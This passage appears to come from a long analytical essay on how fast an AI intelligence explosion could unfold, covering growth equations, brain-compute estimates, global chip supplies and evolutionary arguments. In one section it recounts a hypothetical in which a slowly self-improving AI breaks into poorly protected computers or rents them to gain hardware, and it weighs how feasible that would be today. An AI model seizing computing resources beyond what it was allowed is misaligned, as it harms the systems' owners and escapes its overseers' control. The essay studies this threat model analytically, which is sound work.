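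The amount of hardware enters through C^λ, which sets the starting pace but doesn't change p. In the slow example, where λ is 0.4, a hundred times as many chips would make research 6.3 times faster throughout and cut takeoff from 43 years to about seven. A decelerating loop with a large hardware surplus could therefore have a shorter takeoff than an accelerating loop on fewer chips.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which higher economic output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, with software research fully automated and 5% of work in other sectors automated, the model reached a vertical asymptote within six years.

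These models assume that λ stays the same however many AI researchers there are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of finding, making and testing improvements. There is a limit to how many researchers can usefully work at once, and better tools can raise it only after someone has invented them.

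Trammell describes three possible outcomes. If the tools for dividing up work improve at least as fast as the supply of research labour grows, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

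An r above 1 therefore doesn't establish that growth would explode, although in Trammell's model an r below 1 still rules out an explosion as long as the stock of chips is fixed. He expects replacing human researchers with AIs to raise the limit a great deal at first, since new copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share code and results immediately. He suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and seeing when extra agents stop helping.

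### Growth without a vertical asymptote

In the equation with A^p, all growth faster than exponential leads to a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this follows from the choice of equation. Take any rule dA/dt = f(A). The time needed to climb from A₀ to a higher level A₁ is

t = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to A₁

Growth has an asymptote only if this total stays finite as A₁ goes to infinity. For f(A) = A log A, the total also goes to infinity. Growth is then doubly exponential, meaning that the logarithm of A grows exponentially. A eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is finite at every date. Ord thinks such a rule could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because their discoveries help one another.

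Growth by A log A has no asymptote, but this makes little difference to the length of a takeoff. At the table's starting pace, and with A in units that make log A equal to 1 at the start, it reaches a thousandfold gain in 6.0 years. Growth with p = 1.5, which does have an asymptote, takes 5.6 years.

Ord's second result is that growth can't have a vertical asymptote if the generation time, the length of each cycle, is constant. In a smooth equation, every improvement takes effect at once, but in a real feedback loop, researchers have to finish a system before it can help with the next one. Only a finite number of cycles can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can still be fast. If A starts at 1 and each cycle adds A², the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. With four-month cycles, it passes a thousandfold gain in 16 months.

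An asymptote requires the generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to be finite, as in the speed explosion without a floor. Provided that A has no upper limit, the gains can be tiny. Ord illustrates this with two loops that he designed to be extreme:

- In the first, the nth cycle takes 1/n of the original time and multiplies A by 2^A. The generation times do not shrink fast enough, so there is no asymptote.
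- In the second, the nth cycle takes 1/n^1.01 of the original time and adds only 1/n to A. There is an asymptote.

The ranking reverses if the first cycle lasts a year and the loops are compared by how long they take to achieve a thousandfold gain. Starting from A = 1, the loop with no asymptote needs three cycles, or 22 months, while the one with an asymptote needs just over a century. Ord's theorem is about whether growth reaches infinity, which is a poor guide to the length of takeoff. Ord himself warns against taking comfort from it, since even a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of progress into each year.

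A short run of data can establish little about how growth will continue. If AI ability (A) grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, people might think it was approaching a vertical asymptote. Ord calculates that A would be growing as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which has no such asymptote, though A would still be a thousand times higher after about a year.

A cycle that includes training a new model from scratch is slower than one that only adjusts an existing model. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, his 2025 research note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson tentatively concludes that if progress would otherwise accelerate, retraining makes it accelerate more slowly but does not stop the acceleration. Ord's results are compatible with this, because growth can be faster than exponential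 even when the generation time never changes.

### How the growth would end

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero, and he expects growth to go through several phases. Growth is exponential while people do all the research. As AI takes over, cycles get shorter and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once cycles cannot get any shorter, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. In the speed explosion with a three-month floor, cycles shrink for the first 3.75 years, and speed then doubles every three months until something stops it.

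The limits of intelligence itself could set the ceiling, but Ord lists several other limits that growth might reach sooner. Silicon chips or neural networks might reach the best performance their kind of design allows. The available training data might lack what an AI needs to learn certain skills. Growth could also stall because of some limitation in the AI that started it.

A ceiling lengthens takeoff very little unless it is close to the target or below it. Ord models the ceiling by subtracting a small term from exponential growth, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling on A. If A doubles every two years at first, a thousandfold gain takes 20 years with no ceiling and 22 with a ceiling at 2,000 times the starting level. A ceiling at 1,100 times raises this to 27 years, and with a ceiling at 900 times, A never reaches the target.

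Thorstad gives a historical example of growth that stopped accelerating. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which world population approached infinity as the date neared 13 November 2026. Population had roughly followed this pattern for a long time, but growth then slowed, and in mid-2026 there were a little over eight billion people.

### Fizzle or explode

In the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that an AI improving itself would either run out of improvements quickly or explode. Natural selection had improved brains, and human brains had improved technology, but in both cases what made the improvements had stayed much the same. An AI that improves its own thinking also becomes better at making improvements. Such a system would advance at a speed people could follow only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which Yudkowsky thought unlikely.

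Takeoff can happen on a human timescale even if p in the power-law equation is not exactly 1. Only p = 1 gives a constant growth rate, and it would be a coincidence if p had exactly that value, but every value of p from 0.8 to 1.5 in the table above gives a thousandfold gain in between 5.6 and 43 years. Ord's work further weakens the argument that takeoff on a human timescale requires this coincidence. A loop may have a different exponent at different stages, and a floor on generation time can turn accelerating growth back into a steady exponential.

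Yudkowsky's conclusion holds up better if the starting pace is fast. If A at first doubles in a week instead of two years, the same range of exponents gives a takeoff of between 20 days and five months. He expected a fast start because an AI might suddenly gain access to thousands of times more hardware, and because a processor carries out billions of steps per second while a neuron fires about a hundred times per second. Both reasons are claims about k, and the argument that self-improvement must fizzle or explode does not support them.

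By 2013 Yudkowsky was describing three cases instead of two. In a fizzle, each extra unit of cognitive work brings so little improvement that the gains die out. In an explosion, an AI can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. The middle case is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up an economy that keeps growing exponentially. He attributed this view roughly to Hanson.

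Exponential growth can be slow. *Why AI may not foom*, a 2012 essay on LessWrong, describes an AI built after 80 years of research that is exactly as capable as all the world's AI researchers together. Each year, the AI adds one year's worth of research to the existing 80, an increase of about 1.3%. The essay gives a doubling time of around 58 years, so a thousandfold gain would take almost six centuries. But this depends on measuring software in years of research. If those researchers had been doubling the efficiency of software every year, an AI that matched them would also double it every year at first. At that rate, a thousandfold gain would take ten years.

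### Intelligence and design ability

Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He calls this the proportionality thesis. If a designer 10% better than its predecessor can always build a machine 10% better than the predecessor could, the gain per cycle never shrinks. Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He regarded the difference in their design abilities as relatively small, but Turing designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

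Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it gives no reason to expect the same returns after many rounds of improvement. He also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have designed a computer. It is also not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

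Both criticisms of the Turing example are fair, but a much weaker version of the thesis would still support a takeoff. Chalmers noted that the thesis only has to hold for one type of AI, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also showed that the argument works without a general measure of intelligence. It could use programming ability, for example, if better programmers can build still better programmers and the other abilities that matter improve along with programming ability.

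Takeoff fails if the gains shrink too quickly. If they halve each cycle, ability soon levels off, as it did for the machines that never reached a score of 120. If each gain is only 1% smaller than the one before (10%, then 9.9%, then 9.8%), AI passes a thousandfold gain after 125 cycles and eventually levels off at about 17,000 times its starting ability. With four-month cycles, the thousandfold gain takes almost 42 years, compared with 24 if the gains stay at 10%. If each gain is 2% smaller than the last, ability levels off at about 130 times its starting value and never reaches a thousandfold gain.

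## Whether existing hardware is enough for a seed AI

The equations for takeoff treat the amount of hardware as given. A seed AI can start on existing computers only if there are enough of them to run a human-level system, preferably in many copies, and to train its successors. No existing system can do everything a capable person can, so estimates of how much computation such a system needs usually start from the human brain.

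### Counting the brain's operations

In 2020, Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of the computing speed that would be enough, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task the brain can. He consulted more than thirty experts for the estimate, which he made for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, and summarized in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*. The minimum speed could be much lower. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in the only bridge over a river, which shows how many bricks are enough but not whether a better design would need fewer.

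His main method counts signals between nerve cells. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, or spike, along a branching fibre. The branches end at synapses, the junctions where the spike can affect other neurons. The calculation has four steps:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. A neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times per second on average, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.
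3. A simple model of what one spike does to the receiving neuron takes about 1 FLOP. Carlsmith allowed up to 100, in case the effect is more complicated.
4. Multiplying these gives between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

Working out whether each neuron fires takes additional computation. Models of this use between 100 and a million FLOP per second for each neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain as before. Carlsmith thought that learning would plausibly fit within this range, and that the brain's other signals would add little because many of them are slower or less precise.

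Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the human brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10²¹ is needed. His other methods gave widely varying estimates. Scaling up from the retina gives 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on the model of the retina. One very detailed neural-network model of a single neuron would imply about 10²¹ for the whole brain. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ ordinary FLOP per second, but matching the brain could take more than that, since the brain may not compute with anything like ordinary FLOP.

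### One gaming computer

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued for a lower figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He gave a 75% probability that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090, a top graphics card of the time, could run a human-level AI at human speed. He counted an AI as human-level only if it was as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. But his estimate was for roughly three years after people learn how to build such an AI, so the first one could need far more hardware.

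Byrnes took the lower end of each of Carlsmith's ranges as the better guess: 10¹⁴ synapses, a firing rate nearer 0.1 than 1 per second, and 1 FLOP per spike. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ he gives for the card. He considered even this very conservative, because programmers could use the brain's methods without simulating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly or by simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator, which is orders of magnitude slower. He later added the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play its games, but a perfect imitation had trouble running at full speed on a 3-gigahertz machine.

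He guessed that avoiding neuron-by-neuron simulation might save a factor of 100, but admitted that he gave no justification for that number. The 10¹⁴ figure does not depend on this guess.

The brain may also be a poor guide to how much computing a particular skill needs. Byrnes cites Christiano's remark that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can beat any human at chess. A network with fewer than 50 million parameters is probably enough, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought that science makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised if human ingenuity could eventually fit a human-level AI onto a home computer from 1995. But 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for such an AI five years after its first demonstration,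 which is 3,000 times Byrnes's figure.

### Memory, bandwidth and sparse connections

A chip can only do arithmetic on data that have reached it from memory. Memory bandwidth is the maximum rate of this transfer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as especially important for running AI on long inputs or outputs. An RTX 4090 can move about 10¹² bytes per second.

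Byrnes separately estimated how much information the brain stores. He reasoned that about a tenth of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, holds the kind of knowledge found in a language model, such as grammar and general facts, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes. The card could read that much a hundred times per second, which he thought was very likely enough, especially since people seem to use only a little of their memory at any moment. In June 2024 he raised the estimate to 100 gigabytes because a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word.

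He kept his 75%, saying that he had already allowed for errors of that size, but the correction still weakens his case. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so five would be needed to hold 100 gigabytes, and a single card could read that much only ten times per second. His figure of 100 gigabytes is an upper bound, though, and the true amount could fit on one card.

Critics of the estimate count synapses instead. A computer engineer who works on AI chips allowed one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, or 68 terabytes. By this calculation, fewer than fifty data-centre chips could do the arithmetic, but storing the synapses would take about 960 chips and cost perhaps $50 million. *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the physical limits of brains and computers, reaches a similar result. A single graphics chip from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed,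 but it has less than a thousandth of the memory needed. A thousand chips could hold the network and could then run a thousand copies of it.

The thousand copies are possible because they all share the same stored connections, much as one set of a language model's parameters can serve many users. The machine must have enough memory to hold those connections, but each further copy needs little more. If each copy has to learn separately as it works, the copies' connections will differ, and each copy will need memory for its own. Byrnes considers this kind of continuous learning essential for human-level AI.

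The brain's connections are also sparse, with each neuron connected to only a small fraction of the others nearby, while graphics chips run fastest on dense grids of numbers. One reader of Byrnes's essay calculated that a dense version of the brain would have 10¹⁵ connections, most of them zeros, and would need 10¹⁷ FLOP per second to update them all a hundred times a second. A program that skipped the zeros would need far less arithmetic but would have to fetch about 10¹⁴ bytes per second, which is the bandwidth of a hundred RTX 4090s. Another critic also arrived at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, by allowing 1,000 FLOP per second for each synapse to cover the complicated ways synapses change during learning.

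Byrnes replied that a program does not have to store a number for every synapse, because a cluster of a hundred neurons might be doing something a chip can do in a few steps. He also pointed out that existing models handle language, speech and images with 100 to 100,000 times less memory than 68 terabytes.

The critics answered that the brain uses extra memory to save arithmetic, so a compressed version would need more arithmetic. Byrnes tested this on GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He guessed that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP and is roughly equivalent to 0.3 seconds of thought in the language-related tenth of the cortex, which he estimated would take 3 × 10¹² FLOP. GPT-3 would then need a tenth as much arithmetic as the brain. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter gives about 10¹² FLOP for GPT-3, which is still only a third of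 the brain's figure, whereas the critics' argument implies that the brain should need less arithmetic than GPT-3. The comparison assumes that one pass through GPT-3 is worth as much as one human thought, which the critics would dispute.

The objections make it doubtful that one gaming PC is enough, which matters a great deal for regulating human-level AI. They matter less to whether a takeoff could start on existing hardware, because OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, a thousand times the $50 million that the 68-terabyte machine would cost.

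### How many copies the world's chips could run

Analysts add up different kinds of AI chip by converting them to an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or about 2 × 10¹⁵. That is about twice the speed Carlsmith thought was probably needed.

Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and 12 to 16 million of these were in operation. At the higher figure, they could together perform about 3.2 × 10²² operations per second. The largest site that Epoch AI had observed by late May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100-equivalents. By November the largest by power was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest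 AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw 1,037 megawatts, more than the city of San Diego uses on average.

Dividing these speeds by the estimates for one brain gives the number of human-level systems that could run at human speed:

| Estimate | FLOP per second for one copy | One H100 | Prometheus, May 2026 | World, end of 2025 |
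|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10¹⁴ | 20 | 15 million | 320 million |
| Middle | 10¹⁵ | 2 | 1.5 million | 32 million |
| High | 10¹⁷ | 1/50 | 15,000 | 320,000 |
| Extreme | 10²¹ | 1/500,000 | 1 | 32 |

These numbers are somewhat too high, because chips rarely sustain their peak speed. Memory could lower them further. Suppose each H100-equivalent has 80 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3 × 10¹² bytes per second, roughly as an H100 does. The world's chips could then run about 480,000 copies if each had to fetch its own 10¹⁴ bytes per second, or about 19,000 if each needed 68 terabytes to itself. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI development, likewise uses memory bandwidth rather than operations per second to estimate how many AI research agents a company could run.

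So unless the extreme estimate is right, the world already has a large hardware surplus. Even 19,000 full-time researchers would be more than any AI laboratory employs. But no organisation controls all these chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts the median estimates for the end of 2025 at 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. OpenAI's share could run 3.4 million copies under the middle estimate and 34,000 under the high one. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users, so using all its compute for research would mean shutting down its products.

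Much smaller sites would also have more computing power than a seed AI needs. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts a large Chinese data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 160,000 copies under the middle estimate and 1,600 under the high one.

### Compute for training

Hardware that can run a human-level system is useful only to someone who can train one. Carlsmith warned that the compute and data needed for training could remain far out of reach long after computers were fast enough to run the trained system.

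One estimate of the training requirement is the amount of computing a person's brain does while growing up. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. GPT-3's training took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ and the largest training runs of 2025 at about 5 × 10²⁶. The leading laboratories rarely publish these figures, so the size of the largest run in 2026 is uncertain. Existing hardware allows much larger runs than those of 2025. If Prometheus sustained a fifth of its peak 8-bit speed for 100 days, it would perform 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

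| Estimate for the brain | Thirty years of learning | Largest runs of 2025 | 100 days on Prometheus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10²³ FLOP | 5,000 lifetimes | 26,000 lifetimes |
| Middle | 10²⁴ FLOP | 500 lifetimes | 2,600 lifetimes |
| High | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 lifetimes | 26 lifetimes |

Under the extreme estimate, a lifetime's learning takes 10³⁰ FLOP, almost 400 times more than Prometheus could perform in 100 days.

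If AI systems learned as efficiently as people do, and the low or middle estimate is right, laboratories would have had enough compute to train a human-level system years ago. Present methods may waste most of the compute they use. Thirty years may also be the wrong comparison, because evolution has already structured a newborn's brain, and repeating evolution would take vastly more compute than one lifetime.

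This affects the length of takeoff because training is part of the improvement cycle. At the same speed, Prometheus would need about 19 days for a training run the size of the largest in 2025. Under the middle estimate, it could perform a human lifetime's worth of computing in less than an hour. A seed AI that discovered how to learn as efficiently as a person could therefore shorten its cycle a great deal without any new chips. The cycle might still take more than an hour, since some lessons build on earlier ones and have to be learned in sequence.

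The efficiency of learning also affects how many copies the training hardware could run afterwards. Byrnes compares people and AI by the ratio of training compute to the compute needed to run for a year. For a 20-year-old engineer, the ratio is about twenty. For AI, he cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, that it might be several hundred million. The earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters falls in between, since its training compute could run one copy at a person's pace for about 95,000 years. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap between people and AI. If the ratio for human-level AI is close to twenty, and his hardware estimate is also right, small groups could train such a system as well as run it.

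### What present models can do

Estimates based on the brain matter less now that AI models do difficult intellectual work on existing chips. By late 2026 they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Both skills are useful in AI research, which consists largely of programming and applied mathematics.

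They may also do this work with much less computing than a brain. Laboratories do not usually publish the sizes of their models, but one that used a trillion parameters for every token and produced ten tokens per second would need 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, a fiftieth of the middle estimate for the brain. A model that writes out long chains of reasoning uses many more tokens, which would reduce this advantage and could eliminate it.

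These models are not yet full seed AIs. People still choose most of the research goals, and the models generally do not change their parameters as they work. An AI agent can keep notes on its findings, but its underlying abilities stay the same until the laboratory trains it again. In 2023 Byrnes thought people's main remaining advantage was working out how to do things they did not already know how to do. The new proofs have weakened that claim, at least in mathematics.

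None of these shortcomings is obviously due to a lack of chips to run the models on. Better training methods or more compute for training might remove them.

### Shulman's dilemma

In an online discussion in 2010, someone argued that takeoff would require repeated doublings of hardware, because rewriting software would not be enough. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, replied with a dilemma:

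- If hardware is the main thing delaying AI, then AI should arrive fairly soon, since hardware is improving quickly.
- If software is the main thing delaying AI, then hardware will have passed the minimum requirement by the time the software is ready. The first systems will be able to run fast or in many copies, or else their programs will be so wasteful that better software could greatly reduce the hardware they need.

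He concluded that it was hard to believe both that AI was a long way off and that it would be short of hardware when it arrived. His opponent tried to reconcile the two claims by supposing that AI would need special hardware, with artificial neurons that formed physical connections to one another, and that people would take decades to find the program for it. Ordinary computers would then be no use to the first AI. So far, AI has not developed this way, since today's leading models run on mass-produced chips that can also run other models.

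The years since 2010 fit the second half of the dilemma better. The Fugaku supercomputer reached 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 2020, enough for 400 human-level systems under the middle estimate, but nobody had the software. In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that developing AI sooner would probably make takeoff slower because there would be less surplus hardware. By then a surplus had existed for years, and Byrnes thought it was much too late for this approach to work.

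The main problem with the dilemma is that it treats software and hardware as separate causes of delay. A modern AI model gets nearly all of its ability from training, so a laboratory may lack the right software only because it lacks the hardware to train it. In that case, human-level AI would arrive once the largest affordable training run was large enough, and it would seem to have no spare hardware.

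But a model trained on all of a laboratory's hardware can't need all of that hardware to run. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running. If one copy producing ten tokens per second took up an entire data centre, the same data centre could train the model on only 29 million tokens in 100 days. That is equivalent to a few hundred books, whereas language models are trained on trillions of tokens. Any model trained on that much text within a few months can therefore run in a great many copies on the hardware that trained it.

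The surplus would be smaller if the model had to produce a huge amount of text to match a person's work. The first human-level systems could easily have this problem, since they might succeed only by reasoning at great length or making many attempts. Shulman's point about wasteful programs would then apply, because the reasoning could be made much shorter.

A developer training at the limit of available compute cannot suddenly train a much larger successor. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 11% of the world's operating AI compute, so taking over all the rest would give it only nine times as much. That room for growth may not last. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with a fifth of the world's AI compute and increase their own a third faster than the world total grows. They would hold about 80% of it within five years, and could then grow only about as fast as the industry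 could build chips and data centres.

Shulman's conclusion therefore still holds for running AI, but only partly for training it. The first human-level system could probably run in thousands of copies or more, but they would all compete for the same chips to test their ideas and train the next model. His claim that AI limited by hardware would arrive soon also depends on hardware continuing to improve quickly. If investment in chips collapsed, human-level AI could take a long time to arrive and still be short of compute for training.

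### A slow self-improver that gains more hardware

Yudkowsky gave an example in 2008 of how surplus hardware might change the speed of takeoff. An AI running on a thousand processors improves itself so slowly that the changes it has already planned would take fifty years. It then breaks into a large number of poorly protected computers on the internet, or earns enough to rent them. He guessed that if the AI's methods made poor use of the extra power, 10,000 times as much hardware might make it improve itself only ten times as fast, which would still cut the fifty years to five. Every later improvement to its software would also take effect on 10,000 times as much hardware.

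He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until a chain reaction can sustain itself. The comparison implies more than Ord's growth equation does. Adding uranium can make a fading reaction grow, but in the equation extra chips only give the feedback loop a faster start.

How much the AI gains also depends on who owns it. The table applies Yudkowsky's guess to several increases in hardware and compares it with a case where the AI improves itself in direct proportion to its hardware.

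| Change | Increase in hardware | Fifty years of work, by Yudkowsky's guess | In direct proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's example | 10,000 times | 5 years | 2 days |
| OpenAI takes over all the world's AI chips | 9 times | 29 years | 5.4 years |
| A small group goes from 1,000 H100s to 300,000 | 300 times | 12 years | 2 months |
| A small group goes from 1,000 H100s to all the world's AI chips | 16,000 times | 4.4 years | 27 hours |

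The direct-proportion column is a limiting case because it assumes the AI never has to wait for one result before starting on the next.

A leading laboratory already has so much hardware that it could not gain nearly as much as the AI in Yudkowsky's example, so the example fits a small group better. Byrnes thinks a start-up or university could plausibly be the first to build human-level AI, because people experiment far more on small clusters than on giant ones and might find a much more efficient kind of algorithm there.

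Such a group would still have to get the chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year. To rent on that scale, a small group would first have to convince investors, which would probably take months and reveal that it had found something. Stealing the computing power would be harder than in 2008, when Yudkowsky was thinking of ordinary computers on the internet. Most of the chips that matter are now in large data centres, whose paying customers would soon notice if their work stopped.

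## The argument from faster digital evolution

Human-level intelligence has arisen once, as far as anyone knows, through a slow process with no designer. One argument for a short takeoff is that a digital version of that process could go much faster:

1. Natural selection produced human intelligence from random variation, without foresight.
2. A computer can also make variants of a program, test them and keep the best, and each round can take far less time than an animal generation.
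3. An engineer or an AI that understands the program can pick more promising changes than chance would.
4. People and computers can therefore get from simple programs to human-level AI much faster than evolution got from simple nervous systems to humans.
5. The steps just beyond human intelligence are not much harder than the steps that led up to it.
6. A seed AI can therefore go from human level to superintelligence much faster than evolution could.

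The fifth statement often goes unstated, although the first four do not support it. The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because biological evolution is so slow. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. A process ten thousand times faster would still need 600 years to produce as much change. It would have to be a million times faster than evolution to finish in six years, and about 300 million times faster to finish in a week.

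### Possibility and speed

Chalmers used evolution to argue that human-level AI is possible. Evolution produced human intelligence without being intelligent, so people should be able to use their intelligence to produce it much faster. He accepted that the argument fails if evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to repeat.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two versions of this argument. The first takes evolution's success as a sign that the problem is not extremely hard, so engineers will probably solve it by some method. Moravec reasoned this way when he compared AI to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. This version depends on how inventive engineers are. In the second, engineers run evolution itself on fast enough computers, so the argument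 depends on how much computing evolution would take.

Both versions are about whether and when human-level AI will arrive. To argue that AI would go beyond that level, Chalmers relied on an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Artificial evolution probably is extendible, because anyone who had evolved a human-level AI could improve the algorithm, or run it for longer, and get something more intelligent.

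Faster digital evolution is a good reason to expect progress to continue past human level, unless humans are near a limit, but we can infer little from it about the pace. If an evolutionary algorithm took thirty years to reach human level, it might take another thirty to go equally far beyond it.

Yudkowsky tried to estimate the pace of AI progress from the fossil record. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to produce *Homo erectus*, an early human species, and less than two million more to produce modern humans. He would therefore be astonished if engineers needed 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach human level. Most of the work should already be done at the *Homo erectus* stage, because even chimpanzees share the great majority of our brain's architecture.

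He admitted that engineers might find the early stages far easier than evolution did and the last stage only slightly easier, but he saw no evidence for such a pattern. Present AI systems are some evidence for it. Computers could beat any human at chess decades before they could hold a conversation, so AI has not acquired abilities in the order that animals did, and no AI model corresponds to *Homo erectus*.

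Yudkowsky also argued that successive improvements to the brain had not been getting less useful. In a standard model of evolution, a mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the population. If each new improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the last, few would have spread and brain evolution would have slowed. But a small gain in ability can bring a much larger gain in reproduction, as in the runaway sexual selection Yudkowsky mentioned, where everyone prefers the cleverest partner available.

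Even if he is right about all of human evolution, the record stops at modern humans, and Bostrom defines takeoff as starting at that level. The fifth statement therefore extends the trend past the last data point.

### Bigger brains and faster processors

In a much-repeated comparison from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold over some five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. At those rates, brain size doubled about every two million years, and the AI's hardware would double about every 24 seconds.

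The comparison shows that an AI would not have to wait for its "brain" to grow if the extra hardware already exists and the AI can access it. But this expansion is a single jump and cannot continue at that rate. A leading laboratory's AI would already have too large a share of the world's chips to expand that much.

Five thousand times the hardware also does not mean five thousand times the intelligence. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that a human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees together do not match one human's intelligence. He thought better mental "software" accounted for most of the difference, and that brains grew because the better software made a larger brain worth having. If so, the five million years went mostly into improving the design, which copying does not speed up.

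He also compares a neuron, which fires about 100 times a second, with a processor that runs at two billion cycles a second, which is 20 million times faster. This difference matters for work that has to happen in sequence. If people had talked without a break for the last 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, they would have made about 10¹² remarks. A single processor can carry out about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day.

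But a processor step is much smaller than a remark or a thought. A large language model may need trillions of steps to produce one token. A model that writes 100 tokens a second is about thirty times faster than a person speaking. That is a large advantage, enough to fit a year of reading and reasoning into twelve days, but it is far less than a factor of 20 million. It also doesn't speed up experiments that the AI has to wait for.

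By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought that faster hardware would be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. Processors had barely become faster at sequential work since 2004. He expected an AI to gain more from better algorithms and from spreading onto existing machines than from waiting for new chips.

### The compute needed to repeat evolution

How much computing would it take to rerun evolution? In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made an estimate as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, calls her report the landmark AI forecast of the early 2020s. She reasoned as follows:

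- Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds.
- The typical animal over that time was something like a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs the equivalent of about 10⁴ FLOP per second.
- About 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment, which makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second in total.
- Over the whole period, that comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The retrospective gives 10⁴⁵ for the same estimate, but Cotra's inputs multiply to 10⁴¹.

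Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation eight years earlier. They multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, then by ten to account for all other animals, to get 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. Simulating one neuron takes from about 1 FLOP per second, in a very abstract model, to about 10¹⁰ in a very detailed one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than real time.

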